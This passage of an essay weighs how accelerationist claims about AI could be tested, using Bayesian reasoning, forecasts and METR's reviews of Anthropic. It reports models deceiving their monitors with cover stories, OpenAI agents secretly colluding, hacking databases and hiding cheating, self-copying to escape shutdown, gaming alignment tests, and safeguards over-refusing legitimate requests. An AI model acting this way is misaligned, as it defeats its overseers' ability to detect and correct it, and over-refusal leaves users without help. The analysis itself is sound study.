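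Sources also told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. If this is true, it is stronger evidence against Belrose and Pope's view than Hubinger's experiment was, because nobody is said to have put the deception there on purpose. The sources are anonymous and the tests are unpublished, so outsiders can't yet tell how often it happens.

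The first reactions came largely from Democrats. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes a congressman, a senator, a former White House adviser and several commentators, but no leading accelerationist. The best guide to how accelerationists might answer is what Sacks had been saying since the spring of 2025. On a podcast that May, he called losing control of superintelligence a legitimate worry, but said people were hyping it to a level "there's simply no evidence for", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan piece in his favour. That suggests evidence would matter to him. By September 2026, after several serious incidents, he was telling CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

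The same month, Constantin reports, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. So he accepts slowing down when the labs choose it. This is hard to reconcile with his other arguments. In June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned against restricting access to the most advanced American models, saying of the pro-innovation strategy that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". In August he said that China would win if the government tested models before release. A voluntary delay would presumably help China just as much as an equally long one caused by government testing, unless Sacks is counting on other American companies to carry on.

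The theory that the labs spread fear for their own advantage doesn't fit the Axios report very well. It might explain why executives ask for rules that burden their smaller rivals, but not why employees would want their own company to stop training models, which would presumably cost them money. On the morning the report appeared, Anthropic's shares also fell below their IPO price, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

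The report should alarm Verdon by his own standard. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities between one company or country and the rest, and Mills describes two companies that have models far more powerful than anything the public can use and are debating whether to keep future ones to themselves. Verdon's remedy for such a gap is to spread the technology more widely, but releasing models that their own makers can't control would be unlikely to make anyone safer. He would have to decide whether the gap or the release is more dangerous.

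The clearest condition comes from someone outside the movement, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* quotes him as saying that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove to be unsafe. Nvidia sells chips to the labs, so shutting them down would cost it sales. But Huang also dismissed the current fears as a distraction, and in the quoted remark he doesn't specify what would count as proof or who would judge it.

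## What would a testable version look like, and could the test come in time?

Huang's condition would be testable if he specified what counts as unsafe, how much of it is too much, the deadline, and who decides. Similar additions would make most accelerationist claims testable. Defenders of these claims would also have to commit to their auxiliary assumptions beforehand, so that they couldn't blame a new one each time a prediction failed.

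The table below gives testable versions of four claims. The thresholds and dates are only illustrations, and no accelerationist has accepted them. Anyone who disagrees with a number could replace it, but only before seeing the result.

| Claim | What to measure | Result that would count against it | Assumptions fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is favoured | World energy use | Use in 2036 is less than 10% above its 2026 level | Regulation and efficient machines are no excuse; a world war voids the test |
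| Markets select safe AI | Combined market share of the fifth of AI products with the worst safety records | The share rises two years running before the end of 2030 | Auditors publish the records; sellers pay for the harm their products do |
| AI has no goals of its own | How often AI agents break an explicit restriction to finish a task, in a random sample of ordinary use | More than once in 10,000 tasks during 2027 | The cause doesn't matter, so role play and faulty training count; outside reviewers can read the logs |
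| Benefits exceed risks | Median estimate of the probability of catastrophe, from forecasters with good records on shorter-term questions | Above 9% in January 2028 | The person's risk threshold is 9%; slowing down would lower the risk |

World energy use has grown 1% to 2% in most recent years, so a strong bias towards growth should pass the first test easily.

Dario Amodei has already given some testimony about the second row of the table. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says his company's safeguards against biological weapons block so many legitimate requests that competitors sometimes advertise their more permissive models against it. Amodei was defending Anthropic's record, so his claim should be discounted somewhat. If he is right, the company is at a commercial disadvantage for protecting people who mostly aren't its customers. The test in the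 table would miss this because it covers only harm that sellers pay for.

The third row depends on good measurement. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that a safety claim is only as sound as the test behind it. A chatbot that refuses every question about suicide scores perfectly on refusals but is useless to someone in a crisis. Similarly, an AI agent could obey every restriction by giving up whenever a task got difficult.

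AI companies are not much better than accelerationists at stating testable claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests leading models, argues that the companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. She adds that a model may do well on alignment tests simply because its training taught it to game them.

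### One observation and two policies

Suppose an accelerationist puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a commercial AI system then copies itself to outside computers to avoid a shutdown. Suppose also that the chance of seeing this within the year was 40% if catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.

odds afterwards = (1 ÷ 19) × 4 = 4 ÷ 19

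Odds of 4 to 19 are a probability of 4 ÷ 23, or about 17%. Someone with a risk threshold of 9% should now want to slow down, while someone who expects more from a successful AI future and has a threshold of 50% should carry on. Both choices can be right even if the two people agree completely about the evidence.

Evidence can still change the second person's estimate. Another independent observation of the same strength would raise it to 46%, and a third would raise it to 77%. If the year had passed without any such event, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.6 ÷ 0.9, and the estimate would have dropped from 5% to about 3.4%.

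How much the observations should change the estimate depends heavily on whether they are independent. Anthropic reports that its four incidents of unauthorised access to real companies' systems all happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Counting each incident separately with a ratio of 4 gives a combined ratio of 256 and raises the estimate from 5% to 93%. Counting the four as one raises it only to 17%. The second figure is probably closer to what the evidence supports, and a pessimist who multiplied all four ratios would be making a serious mistake.

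### Early signs and slow alarms

Only a catastrophe could decisively refute the claim that there will be no catastrophe, so any useful test has to look for early signs. These are weaker evidence, since each one may have an innocent explanation. They also have to appear early enough for people to notice them, agree on what they mean and act.

It can take months to notice that a model may have crossed a warning threshold. In its August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic concluded that the danger from AI speeding up AI research was low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July.

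The same day, METR released the results of a closer investigation, for which four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that they estimated the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. At double speed, a 16-week delay allows as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

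This fits poorly with Verdon's prediction of a single steady exponential, because growth faster than exponential would look like this at first. But it could also be a one-off jump, and METR's measure relies on well-specified tests, which may not reflect everything that matters. Still, the result surprised even some people who worry about AI, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

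Accelerationists can fairly complain that they have no way to check METR's findings about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to several interpretations. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) objects that the published version "is missing too much". Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that, apart from one jump, progress has continued at its old pace.

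Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but it applies most strongly when the speed-up is large, which is when outsiders most need to see the evidence.

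### Learning from mistakes

Many accelerationists would reply that this is the wrong way to look for safety, because people learn to make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners in service, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure inside until the cabin split. They concluded that repeated flights had fatigued the metal. Nobody had worked all this out from first principles before the Comet flew, and manufacturers built later aircraft differently as a result.

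Popper would have had some sympathy. He thought that knowledge grows through trial and the elimination of error, and he recommended reforming society in small steps so that people could correct their mistakes. But this method works only if the errors are visible and enough people survive them to apply the lesson. The Comet crashes met both conditions, since everybody knew about them and the rest of the world was still there to learn from them.

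Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing supporters of technological progress, probably makes the best case for treating AI in this way. They compare the recent AI incidents to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out where it fails. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment (departures from what people want) in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. But they also call misalignment an incoherent concept, which makes it hard to know what evidence of it they would accept.

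Their main example is the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing communicated secretly, hacked into outside databases and covered up their cheating. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards and was running the agents in a poorly secured test environment. The Breakthrough writers explain that training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents had learned to cheat and hide it.

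Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gives a similar explanation but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the AI did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. Both sides attribute the behaviour to badly designed rewards, so the incident alone can't settle their dispute, which is about whether developers will be able to correct the fault as systems become more capable.

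Christiano doubts it because when developers penalise cheating, a model may learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. A test pilot doesn't face this problem, because a wing doesn't learn to hide its cracks. If AI companies penalise the faults they find, a fall in incidents could mean either that the models are safer or that their remaining faults are better hidden. Independent reviewers could try to tell which by planting faults and checking how many the company finds.

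Mistakes can also stay hidden without any deception. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August, after an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. The error did come to light and did no catastrophic harm, which supports the accelerationist reply in one respect. But finding it took about seven months, and staff found it while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review.

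Whether people would survive the error is a harder question. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long argued that people won't get a second attempt at controlling an AI that can overpower them. He returned to the point in a May 2026 post on the "irretrievability" of superintelligence, which Shapira discusses in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy* (2026). Space engineers face a small version of this problem. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones. The mistake was easy to understand afterwards, but nobody could get the spacecraft back.

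An accelerationist can answer that NASA had launched many spacecraft and improved with practice, and that AI developers will likewise learn from weaker systems before they build dangerous ones. This argument depends on whether the lessons carry over to the dangerous systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seem pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones. If safety methods developed on one generation of models kept working on the next without major changes, that would be good evidence for the accelerationist side. Before training each new model, developers could record their predictions about whether the existing methods will work on it.

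Some executives have already become less confident that safety will come with progress. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, says in an interview listed by Shapira in *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* that he used to think alignment would "just fall out" but no longer believes it. His old belief was an empirical claim of the kind accelerationists often make, and he gave it up publicly, though he isn't a leading accelerationist himself.

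### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its argument about misalignment claim by claim, which makes it much easier to criticise than a general assurance. The first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they couldn't do much serious harm unnoticed. The analysis *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies this as the most important claim in the argument.

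*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) for METR, assessed the argument on 20 October. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models, as of July, was low. An accelerationist can fairly quote that, since METR takes the possibility of catastrophe seriously and has no obvious wish to reassure anyone.

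But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Low risk from models with limited capabilities is weak evidence that more capable models will be safe. METR (2025) had also agreed a year earlier that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of that model's limited capabilities. Since then, Anthropic has raised its own rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

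The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Suppose the methods would return a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk really was low, and 80% of the time if it was high. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.2. Someone who began by thinking there was a 5% chance that the risk was high would still think the chance was just over 4% after reading the verdict. These percentages are invented, but any method that usually returns "low" whether the risk is low or high will give similarly weak evidence.

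Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

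An optimist could make the argument from limited capabilities testable by naming the capability that would refute it. This has to happen soon, because models already score so close to the maximum on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests can no longer distinguish between strong models. Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated research in the same report that applied it. Whether the threshold became stricter or looser, outsiders would learn more from one that the company had set before it saw the results.

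### Buterin's conditions for slowing down

Vitalik Buterin shows that someone can be enthusiastic about technology and still say when it should slow down. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agrees that technology has enormous benefits, citing the rise in life expectancy over the last century, and says that even a decade's delay would be extremely harmful. But he thinks that some technologies improve the world much more reliably than others, that maximising profit won't lead people to the right ones, and that AI needs unusual care. He proposes d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which would speed up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines and secure software.

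In January 2025 Vitalik Buterin proposed what to do if AI became too dangerous. According to Coinlive, he would first make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. If that wasn't enough, he would support a global "soft pause" on industrial computing hardware. Blockmedia's *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Suggests Temporary Global Computing Resource Restriction* reports that the pause would last one to two years. In the essay itself, reposted as *Vitalik's new article* (2025), he suggests fitting large AI machines with a chip that needs weekly approval from three international bodies. The approval would cover every machine or none, so nobody could exempt their friends.

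By November 2026 he thought it was already time to slow part of the industry down. Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, reports three reasons he gave for building data centres less quickly:

- Better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years, and probably sooner, what bigger ones could do in two.
- People need the extra time to protect themselves against cyberattacks and biological threats.
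- A one-year delay in AI would slow science by much less than a year, because many other things hold research back.

Evidence could count against each of these reasons. For example, if AI were the main thing limiting medical research, the third would fail and Andreessen's claim about lives lost to delay would gain support. The first reason is also in some tension with the second. If better algorithms soon make up for missing hardware, the slowdown does little harm, but it also gives people little extra time to prepare.

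One accelerationist objection to d/acc is that nobody can reliably tell defensive technology from offensive technology in advance. An AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, and Buterin himself has warned that military technology built for defence easily ends up serving other purposes. The problem is real, but it seems less serious for vaccines or clean indoor air than for software.

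They also object that a switch for the world's AI hardware would be a perfect tool for a tyrant. Verdon regards concentrated power as one of the greatest dangers, and the plan would give three international bodies the power to stop every large computer. Buterin shares the fear. In an essay this month, he rejected a plan for a supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead and then press for a worldwide halt, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The all-or-nothing rule limits favouritism, but a government could still build machines without the chip. If a rival did so in secret, the countries that obeyed the pause would fall behind.

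Buterin specifies which measures he would take, in what order and for how long, but not how much danger should trigger the soft pause, which remains a matter of judgement. Even so, he has said far more than Verdon or Andreessen about what would make him slow down.

### Bets and forecasts

People who dislike stating conditions can show what they expect by betting, but anyone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky solved this problem by having Caplan pay first. Caplan, who thought the danger greatly exaggerated, gave Yudkowsky $100. If AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

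The terms are limited evidence of what Caplan believes. Doubling his money in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation. If he could have earned 3% elsewhere, he would have broken even on average if the world had a 27% chance of ending first. A bet that paid out on an early sign, such as one of the results in the table, would be more informative.

Techno-optimists are often more willing to bet on AI's abilities. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil, whose law of accelerating returns Andreessen invokes, bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. To pass, the computer must persuade human judges, through conversation alone, that it is a person. A win for Kurzweil would confirm his high expectations of AI's abilities, but most pessimists share those expectations.

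Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, made a forecast in 2024 that does bear on the danger. In *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, Shapira describes him as expecting only incremental progress that posed no existential threat to humanity. Shapira, who thinks AI may well kill everyone, says his own side's claims have aged better. METR's finding that progress has doubled in speed supports Shapira. But Casado could say that each new model was still a modest improvement on the last, because "incremental" isn't a specific amount.

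Some pessimists have recently made forecasts that can soon be checked. Mother Jones quotes Daniel Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion, a rapid takeoff driven by AI improving itself, now looks likely to happen in 2027. Christiano said publicly in November that there was a "reasonable chance", within six months, of a disaster that kills very large numbers of people or of the overthrow of a government. If "reasonable" means 10% and neither happens by the end of May, the evidence will favour someone who thought both impossible by a ratio of only 1 to 0.9, or about 1.1.

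We could learn more from Kokotajlo's forecast. Suppose he gives an intelligence explosion by the end of 2027 a probability of 70%, and an accelerationist gives it 10%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3, in the accelerationist's favour. If it does, the ratio is 7 in Kokotajlo's favour, but there may be very little time left to act on that evidence.
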